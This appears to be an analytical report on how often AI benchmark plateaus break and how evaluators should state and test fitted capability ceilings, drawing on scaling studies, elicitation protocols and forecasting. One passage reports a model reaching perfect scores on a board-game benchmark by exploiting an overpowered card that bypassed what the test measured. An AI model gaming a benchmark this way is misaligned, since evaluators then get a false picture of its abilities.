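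If the old model stays flat, as it nearly does at 15%, the new technique probably depends on something only the new model has. In that case, the old plateau fairly measured the old model under both techniques, but not what later models could do. The rerun doesn't establish the old model's ceiling, because a developer may have designed the prompts and tools around the new model. The old one might do better with a simpler version or a little fine-tuning, as small models did with written reasoning.

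## Plateaus that held and how often they break

Written reasoning, search, better scaffolds and reinforcement learning have each overturned well-known plateaus. Plateaus that hold get much less attention, so a list of reversals is weak evidence of how often plateaus break. To judge whether a new plateau will last, an analyst also needs to know how many earlier plateaus held.

### Why reversals dominate the record

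Suppose 100 curves go flat and new techniques later raise 20 of them. If researchers write up nine in ten of the breaks but only one in ten of the plateaus that hold, readers will find 18 breaks and 8 plateaus that held. They will conclude that 69% of plateaus break, when the true figure is 20%. In general,

odds of a break in the record = true odds × (chance of writing up a break / chance of writing up a plateau that held)

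The ratio in brackets is 9 in this example. Nobody knows its value for AI, but it is probably well above 1, because teams can publish a rise in score from 2% to 12% but usually move on without publishing when they try five scaffolds and gain nothing.

Some selection effects work in the opposite direction, making plateaus look more durable than they are. If the second person to test a model finds a better prompt within a week, nobody may report the plateau. A curve that went flat last month counts as holding only because nobody has had time to break it.

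The broadest survey of benchmarks doesn't establish how often plateaus break. To choose their 60 benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues found 190 in 61 documents from AI developers, kept those that appeared in at least five reports, and added others from widely cited papers. They also required up-to-date scores, which excluded BIG-Bench and would exclude most tests that developers had given up on. Their data describe each benchmark at one moment, so they can't show how long a flat stretch had lasted or what ended it. The classification is also sensitive to how much weight their index gives to the size of a test. When Akhtar and colleagues changed that weight, only about a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories, though the ranking changed little.

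### A study of thousands of models

A better denominator comes from *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which followed the same six benchmarks as new models came out. The researchers examined what score a developer could expect from a given amount of pretraining compute, and whether that changed over time. They used about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download, and tested about 2,400 more themselves.

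For each benchmark they estimated a boundary that 98% of models at a given level of compute score below. They chose the 98th percentile over the maximum because a few models always have freakishly high scores. The boundary is a logistic curve,

q(z) = y₀ + L · σ(a + βz)

where z is the base-10 logarithm of the pretraining compute, y₀ is the lowest score, and y₀ + L is the fitted ceiling.

They split the leaderboard into four periods: up to June 2024, then each of the three quarters through March 2025. They fitted the boundary to one period and checked it against the next. If nothing had changed, 98% of the newer models would still score below the old boundary. The table shows their estimates of the scores attainable with 10²⁴ operations, roughly the compute needed to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens.

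| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score | Boundary over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% | Moved at first |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 varied reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH, hardest level | Competition mathematics | 53.9% | Kept rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Stable |
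| GPQA | Expert-level science | 42.4% | Stable |

On the four stable benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This standard is looser than it sounds, because any share from 96% to 100% meets it, and at 96% twice as many models as expected have beaten the boundary.

The additional models, which came out between April 2024 and March 2026 and were not on the leaderboard, provide a longer test. The best of them stayed below the old boundaries on most tasks. The main exceptions were on MATH, where the boundary rose mostly for models with a lot of pretraining compute and barely for smaller ones.

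Post-training probably explains much of the difference between tasks. Models that had only been pretrained already scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval, so better post-training could raise scores more on those two.

### What the stable boundaries leave out

Zhang and colleagues tested every model with the leaderboard's standard method, which may have produced much of the stability. The leaderboard scores BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro by checking which of the listed options the model rates as most probable, so the model writes nothing before it answers. It writes a response only on IFEval and MATH. The four stable benchmarks are therefore the same four on which written reasoning could not raise the score. This could be a coincidence, since the tasks differ in other ways too, but the study can't rule out that the same models would have broken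 those boundaries if they had been allowed to reason in writing.

Using the 98th percentile also hides the start of a break. If a new training method doubles the scores of one model in a hundred, the boundary doesn't move until other developers adopt the method. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a rare but better recipe would put the true limit above their estimate.

Whether a benchmark looks stable also depends on whether compute or model size is held fixed. At fixed compute, the attainable score on MMLU-Pro barely changed. But when Zhang and colleagues fixed model size at 13 billion parameters, the attainable score rose from 15% at the start of their data to 52% at the end. One likely reason is that developers had been training small models on more and more text, which uses more compute for a model of the same size. On the hardest MATH problems, the attainable score at 13 billion parameters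 rose from 3% to 94%.

Almost all the models were open, and none had tools or scaffolds in the tests. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a boundary to leading closed models on GPQA, but that fit is evidence for the shape of the curve, not its stability. The period-by-period checks ended in March 2025, when reasoning training had just begun to spread. So "two of six boundaries moved" is a fair count for open models under one testing method, but not an estimate of how often plateaus break in general.

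### Techniques that help on some tasks only

Most techniques work on a narrower range of tasks than their best-known successes suggest. *To CoT or not to CoT?* by Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) pooled results from more than 100 papers that compared written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) with immediate answers. On average, written reasoning added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as tracking an object's position), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on formal logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8% with it and 56.1% without it.

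Published papers probably overstate the gains, because researchers prefer to report prompts that work. Sprague and colleagues therefore ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves and found the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad exam that preceded MMLU-Pro, written reasoning made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

In 2024, prompting models to write out their reasoning helped little outside mathematics and logic, and an evaluator could have concluded that written reasoning had little use elsewhere. That would have been a poor forecast, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model in the same month as the paper, and training models to reason soon raised scores on science questions too.

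Prompts have since become less useful even where they used to work. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested the instruction to think step by step on GPQA-Diamond. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini gained about 3 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 3, while responses took 20% to 80% longer. These models already reason before they answer, with or without the prompt. If adding it doesn't raise a plateaued score, the evaluator learns almost nothing about the model's ceiling.

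More reasoning can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. In one, models had to say how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, but the question included an irrelevant probability that the apple was a particular variety. Claude models became more distracted by such details the longer they reasoned. In another, models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, some models gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to plausible but less useful facts, such as sleep. Including a few solved examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

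Gema and colleagues built these tasks to expose the problem, so they can't be used to estimate how common it is. The results still show that the largest reasoning budget may not give the highest score, so an evaluator who tests only the maximum setting could mistake a drop caused by overthinking for the model's limit.

The best limit on how much text a model keeps in view can also differ between models. On a board-game benchmark, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compared two limits on how much text a model could accumulate before it had to summarise its work and continue. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points higher with a limit of 250,000 tokens than with one more than three times as high, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the smaller limit, so no single setting was fair to both models.

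### Tasks that need judgment

Some of the clearest remaining weaknesses are on tasks where nobody can quickly judge the work. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added such tasks to those used to calculate its time horizons. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

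METR had seen a similar weakness in June. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

Models can score low on judgment tasks and still be improving, however, and METR's ratings of their test designs have risen. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, according to Newsroom America. The newer rating seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can clear the bar without being useful. Either way, models are getting better at designing tests, though they still do it badly. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on judgment tasks to remain hard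 to establish.

Results on ordinary office work are similar. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they apply to people. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In a smaller test in February, AI had failed every task. The two sets of tasks differ, so the change doesn't measure a growth rate, but it doesn't support the idea of a plateau either. Hong (2026) later tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for an employee.

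### A board game that models could not learn

The curve on EBR-bench really was flat. The benchmark uses Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose the game partly because it is obscure, so models were unlikely to have learned it in training, and partly because players rarely need to interpret images. Players can complete up to 21 objectives in the part the benchmark uses, and a game takes an experienced person two to four hours.

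Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results in July. Models played up to 30 games in a row, were told that only the last fifth of the games would count, and could take notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored about the same at the end as at the start, far below an expert's 20 objectives. Newer models scored somewhat higher than older ones, but only because they started higher.

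The records of play suggest why. The main danger in the game is fatigue, which uses up a player's cards and ends the day early. A random player loses 3.5 cards per round and an expert loses about 0.6. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1, so they got about 8 rounds per day, while an expert gets 15. They didn't improve with practice. They also tried few of the possible starting decks, although the best deck may score twice as much as the worst.

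Epoch AI tried to break its own plateau. In a few informal experiments, letting models run code or use other scaffolds made no significant difference. A strategy guide written by an experienced player added 2 to 3.5 objectives, and a more detailed guide later added more. So the models were better at using good advice than at working it out from their own games. Epoch AI warned that a fairly simple way to get better results might still exist.

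Later that month Generality Labs, an auditing organisation that Epoch AI had hired, praised the game but concluded that the set-up led models to perform below their ability. The models' notes kept contradictions and filled up with anecdotes. The auditors suggested making models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it wanted to measure whether models would do this unprompted.

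A few days before the audit, Epoch AI began measuring learning more directly, by comparing a model's score after eight practice games with its score without practice. Each score is the better of two games, so luck should raise both about equally. In July the difference was zero or negative for every model. Epoch AI reports that by October, Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained 2 to 3.

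By early December three more models had broken the plateau. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first to improve substantially over ten games. The title's comparison with humans is approximate. Epoch AI measured human learning from the first two games to the last two, but people knew the first games wouldn't count, so they may have tried less hard in them.

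Some of the higher scores do not reflect better learning. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to the summaries on Epoch AI's page for Benjamin Ou. The card was legal, and the best human player had used it too, but Epoch AI banned it because it let players skip most of what the benchmark was meant to measure. The ban did not significantly change the scores of several other leading models.

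New models, rather than a new way of testing them, probably broke this plateau. Epoch AI changed several settings between July and December, including the wording of the instructions, but never added the help with notes that the auditors had wanted. It also found that giving models 18 games instead of 10 made little difference. The July finding may well have been right about the models it covered, but it held for AI in general for about three months.

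### Do plateaus break where a machine can check the answer?

One proposed explanation for these differences is that plateaus break on tasks where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning, repeated sampling and coding agents all rely on such checks, and they work less well when an expert needs a week to judge one answer.

Much of the record fits this pattern. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, which mainly cover mathematics and programming. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the boundary that kept rising was for mathematics. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but made no similar claim about judgment.

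But there are exceptions on both sides:

| Task | Can a program mark it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Yes | Plateaus broke repeatedly |
| Software repair and hacking puzzles | Yes | Plateaus broke with tools, then with better models |
| WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) | Yes | Steady progress, with no acceleration |
| GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro at fixed compute | Yes | Boundaries stayed stable |
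| Learning from practice on EBR-bench | Yes | Flat in July 2026, rising by the autumn |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) with more tokens | Partly, against doctors' criteria | Flat |
| Designing AI tests for METR | No | Still weak, but improving |

Automatic checking is therefore not enough by itself. GPQA answers are easier to mark automatically than software repairs, yet the GPQA boundary didn't move, though perhaps only because the models couldn't reason in writing. Automatic checking also seems unnecessary, since METR's own staff judged the test designs and still saw improvement. That improvement could be a side effect of training on checkable tasks, in which case a weaker version of the proposal would still hold.

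A more careful version is that plateaus should break sooner where developers can produce many practice problems with quick, inexpensive feedback, and have a reason to do so. This fits EBR-bench better, because a program could score the games but companies had little reason to train for an obscure board game. Epoch AI made that point in July, and it gives a similar explanation for WeirdML, whose restricted set-up has not been a focus of recent training.

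However, this version can explain any outcome after the fact, because one can always say that developers trained for the task if a plateau broke and didn't if it held. To test it, researchers would have to rate tasks in advance by how cheaply developers could generate training material for them and how much commercial interest they attract, and then see which plateaus broke.

Selection also affects this comparison because, as Hong and colleagues point out, benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. Researchers therefore see most plateaus and breaks in mathematics and programming. A plateau in management or historical research could begin and end without any benchmark recording it, so the shortage of known breaks in such fields is weak evidence that their plateaus last longer.

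### What a fair count would need

None of these studies gives a base rate for how often AI plateaus break, and the available counts measure different things. In the study of open models, two of the six boundaries moved. In the Inverse Scaling Prize, larger models had done worse on all 11 tasks, but on seven of them the decline stopped or reversed when researchers tried a still larger model. Neither sample was meant to represent plateaus in general.

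To build a fair sample, researchers would list plateaus when they first appear, before anyone knows whether they will hold. They would use one rule for what counts as flat and include tasks that need human grading. They would then retest every plateau on a schedule, whether or not they expected a gain, using the techniques available at the time of each test. They would need to rerun the old models as well as new ones to tell whether a gain came from a better model or from having underestimated the old one. If everyone stops using a benchmark, its plateau should count as unresolved from that date, not as having held.

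The frequency of breaks should be given as a rate per year, because a plateau that has lasted five years has had more chances to break than one that has lasted five weeks. If researchers saw 12 breaks while following plateaus for a combined 60 years, the rate would be 0.2 breaks per plateau per year. Assuming this rate is constant, the chance that a plateau lasts two more years is e^(−0.4), or about 67%.

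The sample would also have to be fairly large. If 10 of 30 plateaus broke, the 95% interval for the true share would be about 17% to 53%, and even with 33 breaks out of 100 it would be about 24% to 43%. The real uncertainty is greater, because these intervals treat each break as independent. Written reasoning and then reasoning training each raised scores on many benchmarks within a year or two, so a hundred plateaus may provide only a few separate tests of whether a better technique will turn up.

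## How to state a fitted ceiling and how much to trust it

A claim that a model cannot exceed some score applies to every way of using the model, but evaluators test only a few. They can make the claim more dependable by naming the conditions they tested and separately estimating the chance that an untried technique would do better. That estimate needs some judgment, because nobody has a base rate for how often new techniques overturn plateaus.

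The same steps work for writing such a claim and for reviewing someone else's:

1. Look for faults in the test, and check that the score had almost stopped rising at the largest budget.
2. List every technique tried, then try any others that have worked on similar tasks.
3. State the ceiling together with its conditions.
4. Fit the curve to older data and see how well it would have predicted what came next.
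5. Estimate the chance of a better technique within a stated period, and report it separately from the fit.
6. Name the events that should lead to a new test.

### A weak claim and a strong one

Someone could write that "Claude Sonnet 4.5 cannot carry out a long cyberattack". Readers would not know what anyone had tried, and one success with any tool would refute it. The tests by McFadyen and colleagues on The Last Ones, the simulated attack in 32 steps, support a more careful version:

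In tests published in June 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not finish The Last Ones in five attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. Its progress levelled off well before the token limit. The tests used only one scaffold, which summarised long runs and gave the model no feedback except whether it had finished. They did not include fine-tuning.

This version is less dramatic, but readers can see which results would overturn it. It also avoids the word "cannot". Five failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to 45% per attempt, so most of the evidence for a limit comes from the early levelling-off. The token limit is also less generous than it looks. AISI points to MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs. A recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on it to make progress that earlier models could not.

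A complete claim gives six conditions:

| Condition | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, the company running it, reasoning effort, and whether safeguards were on |
| Techniques | Prompts, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning tried, including those that did not help |
| Budget | Tokens, turns and time per attempt, and how fast the score was still rising at the limit |
| Attempts | Number per task, and the rule for combining or choosing among them |
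| Feedback | What the model learned about whether its answers were right |
| Date | When the tests ran, and when the claim expires |

The same model can perform differently depending on which company runs it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that some providers reduce how much text a model can read or store its parameters less precisely. The guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, suggests running a few tasks first and investigating any large gap from published scores.

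If the score was still rising at the largest budget, there is no ceiling to report, but the evaluator can report the score the model reached as a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of score against compute and comparing older and newer models over the same range of budgets.

### What to fix before the tests begin

Evaluators who choose their methods after seeing the scores can stop whenever the result suits them. They may stop trying new prompts early if they expect a low ceiling, or keep trying scaffolds until one does well by luck if they expect a high one.

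In July 2025, AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* set out a checklist for making this work more rigorous. Researchers establish a baseline score for new techniques to beat, choose a specific type of analysis, and run a pilot study. They keep the data for developing a technique separate from the data for testing it, and they report both failed and successful techniques. The failures are especially important for a ceiling because they are the only direct evidence that better techniques are hard to find.

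The checklist also covers elicitation itself, where researchers fix egregious failures, check that the model has suitable tools, and try the prompting methods that might help, including written reasoning. Elicitation is partly a craft, so AISI treats its more intuitive parts as evolving norms.

Under the International Network's guidance, evaluators experiment freely on two to five tasks, tune prompts and settings on about 70% to 80%, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. They don't look at the final set until tuning is over. They log every setting they try and why they dropped any.

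Dividing the tasks this way makes the final score less precise. At a score of 30%, a standard error of 3 points requires about 230 tasks in the final set, so a benchmark that reserves a quarter of its tasks for that set needs more than 900 in total. According to the guidance, its percentages are a rule of thumb and the number of tuning tasks matters more than their share, so a large benchmark can reserve a larger share for the final score.

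Some failures will first appear in the final test. METR (2024) separates spurious failures, such as those a broken tool might cause, from real ones. Evaluators may fix a spurious failure and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. They should make a good-faith effort to reduce real failures on the practice tasks, but should not correct any that remain in the final test.

*PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol that draws on practices in psychology and software testing, requires evaluators to register their plans in advance. It is better for the plan to fix a stopping rule than to list every permitted technique, because such a list would have ruled out trying Claude Code on CORE-Bench. A team could agree, for example, to stop after five new ideas in a row have each added less than two points on the tuning tasks.

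### Testing the fit on the past

Back-testing shows how well a fit would have predicted later scores. The analyst picks a cut-off date, sets aside every later score and technique, fits the curve to the rest, and calculates an interval for future scores. The analyst then checks whether the next technique's score falls inside that interval. Repeating this with later cut-offs shows how often the intervals were right.

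If the data are cut off at the end of November 2025, CORE-Agent's last three scores on CORE-Bench are 51%, 44% and 42%. A flat line fitted to them is at about 46%. With only three scores, the 95% interval for the next one is wide, from 22% to 69%, assuming normally distributed errors. In December, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% with Claude Code, which is above that interval, although Claude Sonnet 4.5's 62% was inside it.

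A fitted curve can predict the effect of more compute but miss the effect of a new technique. Khatri and colleagues' sigmoid predicted the second half of a reinforcement learning run well, but more precise arithmetic raised the fitted ceiling of one early recipe by nine points. A claim that a model cannot exceed some score has to hold up under new techniques too, which is a harder test.

A fitted ceiling also depends on which scores are used. Zhang and colleagues found that base models, which have only been pretrained, often scored lower than others trained with less compute, whereas the best scores after post-training rose consistently with compute. A plateau among base models may therefore be a poor guide to what developers could build from them.

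Forecasters of ordinary benchmark scores can check their intervals against many cases. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's missing scores from its known ones. Its 80% intervals contained close to 80% of the held-out scores, and the intervals' median width fell from 32.3 points to 23.0 as more scores became available.

New techniques provide only about six well-documented cases: written reasoning, search over many attempts, tools in a loop, test-time training, reasoning training, and scaffolds that preserve a model's reasoning. These are well known because they broke plateaus, so they are not a fair sample. Even a fair sample of six would reveal little about how reliable an analyst's intervals are. Intervals that contain the next result only half the time would still have a 34% chance of containing it in at least four of six cases, and could easily be mistaken for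 80% intervals.

Running more back-tests would require benchmarks that stay useful for years. Epoch AI says the shortage of benchmarks covering a wide enough range of models was the main limit on its study of whether progress had sped up. Analysts should also choose cut-off dates by a rule, such as every six months, because they already know when the breaks happened.

### Converting a technique into extra compute

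To allow for an unknown technique, an evaluator needs some idea of how much past techniques have added. Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare, because five points on one may represent far more progress than five on another. Davidson and colleagues avoid this problem with the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would be needed to match a technique's benefit.

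One of their examples is a verifier that picks the best of many solutions to a mathematics problem. Its developers had people mark every step of the practice solutions, instead of checking only the final answers, and this raised the score by 8 points. A model pretrained with about 200 times as much compute scored 20 points higher without the new marking. If equal multiples of compute add equal numbers of points, the gain is

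200^(8/20) ≈ 8

so the better marking was worth about eight times the training compute.

A technique's effect can sometimes be compared with that of more compute without fitting a curve. On GSM8K, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model writing out its reasoning beat the 540-billion-parameter version answering immediately. Google had trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger model took about nine times the compute. Written reasoning therefore improved the smaller model's score by at least as much as that extra compute would have.

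Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied had gains above 5, and many were above 20, but the range was enormous:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Access to a translation tool, on translation | About 1 (no clear benefit) |
| Marking every step when training a verifier | About 8 |
| Written reasoning, on school word problems | At least 9 |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions with a verifier | More than 26 |
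| Training on human instructions and preferences, as judged by human raters | More than 3,900 |
| Mathematical training and majority voting, on MATH | 1,200,000 (fitted estimate) |

Davidson and colleagues considered some of the highest fitted estimates implausible. They also repeated the estimate for written reasoning with a different family of models, probably trained with a better balance of size and data than PaLM. On seven of eight question sets the gain was only 1.2 to 2, although most of those sets involved little mathematics. The eighth estimate was meaningless because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

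A compute-equivalent gain can be large simply because extra compute barely raised scores. GPT-2's scores on MATH rose by 1.28 points for each tenfold increase in model size, so a technique that added 5 points would have matched an 8,000-fold increase. PaLM's scores on GSM8K with written reasoning rose by about 29 points per tenfold increase, so the same 5 points would have matched only a 1.5-fold increase.

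On a true plateau, the measure cannot be calculated for a technique that takes the score above the fitted ceiling, because no amount of compute would have reached that score on the old curve. An analyst who treats a new technique as equivalent to ten times the compute will predict that it adds nothing on a plateau, because ten times the compute adds nothing there. The measure is therefore useful for curves that are still rising, but an allowance for breaking a plateau should be stated in score points.

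Newer estimates are also rough. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, fitted a sigmoid to scores against pretraining compute and used it to convert the gains of early reasoning models into an equivalent increase in pretraining compute. The central estimate was about 10 times, with a plausible range of 1 to 100 times. Some of that gain came from letting the models write more. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the extra writing and the change in training contributed about equally. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement.

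It is unclear how quickly such gains accumulate. Epoch AI's 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, found too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a growth rate. It also describes a change in model design that produced a 6.3-fold gain in small training runs and a 26-fold gain in runs 30 times larger, so a gain measured at one scale may not apply at another.

Large gains seem to be much rarer than small ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that leading companies often find improvements equivalent to using about 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes 2 times, and occasionally 10 times. On a curve that rises by 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, these improvements would add about 0.8, 3 and 10 points.

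### Adding an allowance for a new technique

Suppose a fitted ceiling is 30% with a standard error of 3 points, and a company wants to know whether the model could pass 50% within a year. A score of 50% is 6.7 standard errors above the ceiling, so the chance based on the fit alone is about 1 in 80 billion.

That figure assumes that nobody finds a better technique. To allow for one, let p be the chance that somebody finds a new technique within the year, q the chance that it adds more than 20 points, and f the chance from the fit alone. Then

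chance of passing 50% = (1 − p) × f + p × q

If p is 40% and q is 60%, the first term is practically zero and the second is 0.4 × 0.6, so the chance is 24%.

Changing the two judgments changes the answer a great deal:

| Chance of a new technique (p) | q = 30% | q = 60% | q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| 40% | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| 70% | 21% | 42% | 63% |

The precision of the fit hardly affects this forecast. Doubling the standard error to 6 points raises it from 24% to 24.03%, and a perfect fit would leave it at 24%. More test questions would therefore barely improve the forecast, whereas a few weeks of trying other scaffolds could change p considerably.

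The height of the fitted ceiling has some effect because it determines how large a gain the new technique must provide. With a ceiling of 35%, a gain of 15 points would be enough. If the chance of a gain falls exponentially with its size, this raises q from 60% to 68% and the answer from 24% to 27%.

The period matters more. If the same odds apply independently in a second year, the chance of at least one large enough gain rises to 42%, so a ceiling needs an expiry date.

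Evaluators can base q on the gains seen on similar tasks. Written reasoning added 39 points to PaLM's score on GSM8K, and Claude Code added 36 points to Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench. But METR's scaffold work in 2024 added only 8 points to GPT-4's score, and written reasoning added less than 1 point on average outside mathematics and logic. A q of 60% might be reasonable for an agent that has been run in only one scaffold, but far too high for a test of factual knowledge.

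Anyone estimating p should also specify whether the technique must work with the existing model. A new training run by the developer counts if the claim is about AI in general, but not if it is about what "this model" can do, so p should be higher for the general claim.

### Whether the allowance is only a guess

A critic could object that 40% and 60% are invented, and that multiplying two guesses gives a third guess that looks like a measurement. The table supports this objection, since someone who wanted an answer of 3% or 63% could choose inputs that produce it.

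But leaving the allowance out is still a guess, because it sets p × q to zero. That is a stronger assumption than any in the table, and the plateau cannot support it. Ge and colleagues favoured a plateau in METR's time horizons, but they accept that the data alone cannot rule out either continued growth or levelling off.

There is also some evidence that informed guesses about progress are more accurate than assuming no progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which 421 people predicted the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The starting scores below include o3's, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

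| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts missed by 10 points on average, while assuming no change would have missed by 30. These forecasts covered new models as well as new techniques, and four benchmarks in one year are a small sample. The 2021 forecasters had done much worse on MATH. Still, the survey suggests that a considered guess can be useful a year ahead, and that it can be too high or too low.

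Publishing the fit, p and q separately, with the reasons for each, is the best protection against false precision, because readers can then substitute their own values. A decision may not need exact values. If a company would add safeguards whenever the chance exceeds 10%, and it accepts a q of 60%, it only has to decide whether p is above 17%.

A safety buffer makes the same allowance without stating a probability. Davidson and colleagues suggest lowering the success rate at which a task counts as passed, or the number of tasks a model must pass before protective measures begin. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as reached if it passed half of the tasks. Choosing those percentages also requires a judgment about how much future techniques could add. Davidson and colleagues think developers may need a smaller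 buffer if they monitor how customers use a model and can restrict it quickly.

### When to test again

Some events make an old ceiling unreliable before its expiry date:

- Someone releases a scaffold that clearly improves the same model on any long task.
- A new technique raises scores on a similar benchmark, even with a different model.
- Tokens become cheap enough for ordinary users to exceed the tested budget.
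- The developer releases the model's parameters or allows customers to fine-tune it.
- Another model solves the task in the same scaffold.
- Somebody finds a fault in the test or its answer key.
- The developer changes the model's safeguards, or the provider changes how it runs the model.

Evaluators should retest the model named in the claim instead of inferring its score from a newer one. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, so a newer model's failure doesn't show that the older one would fail too.

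A retest also has to include some tasks that the model passed before. Rerunning only the failures can raise the score but never lower it, and the model will pass a few by luck. An evaluator testing a new technique should rerun the old one at the same time, on the same tasks and budget, to separate the new technique's effect from changes in the test or the service.
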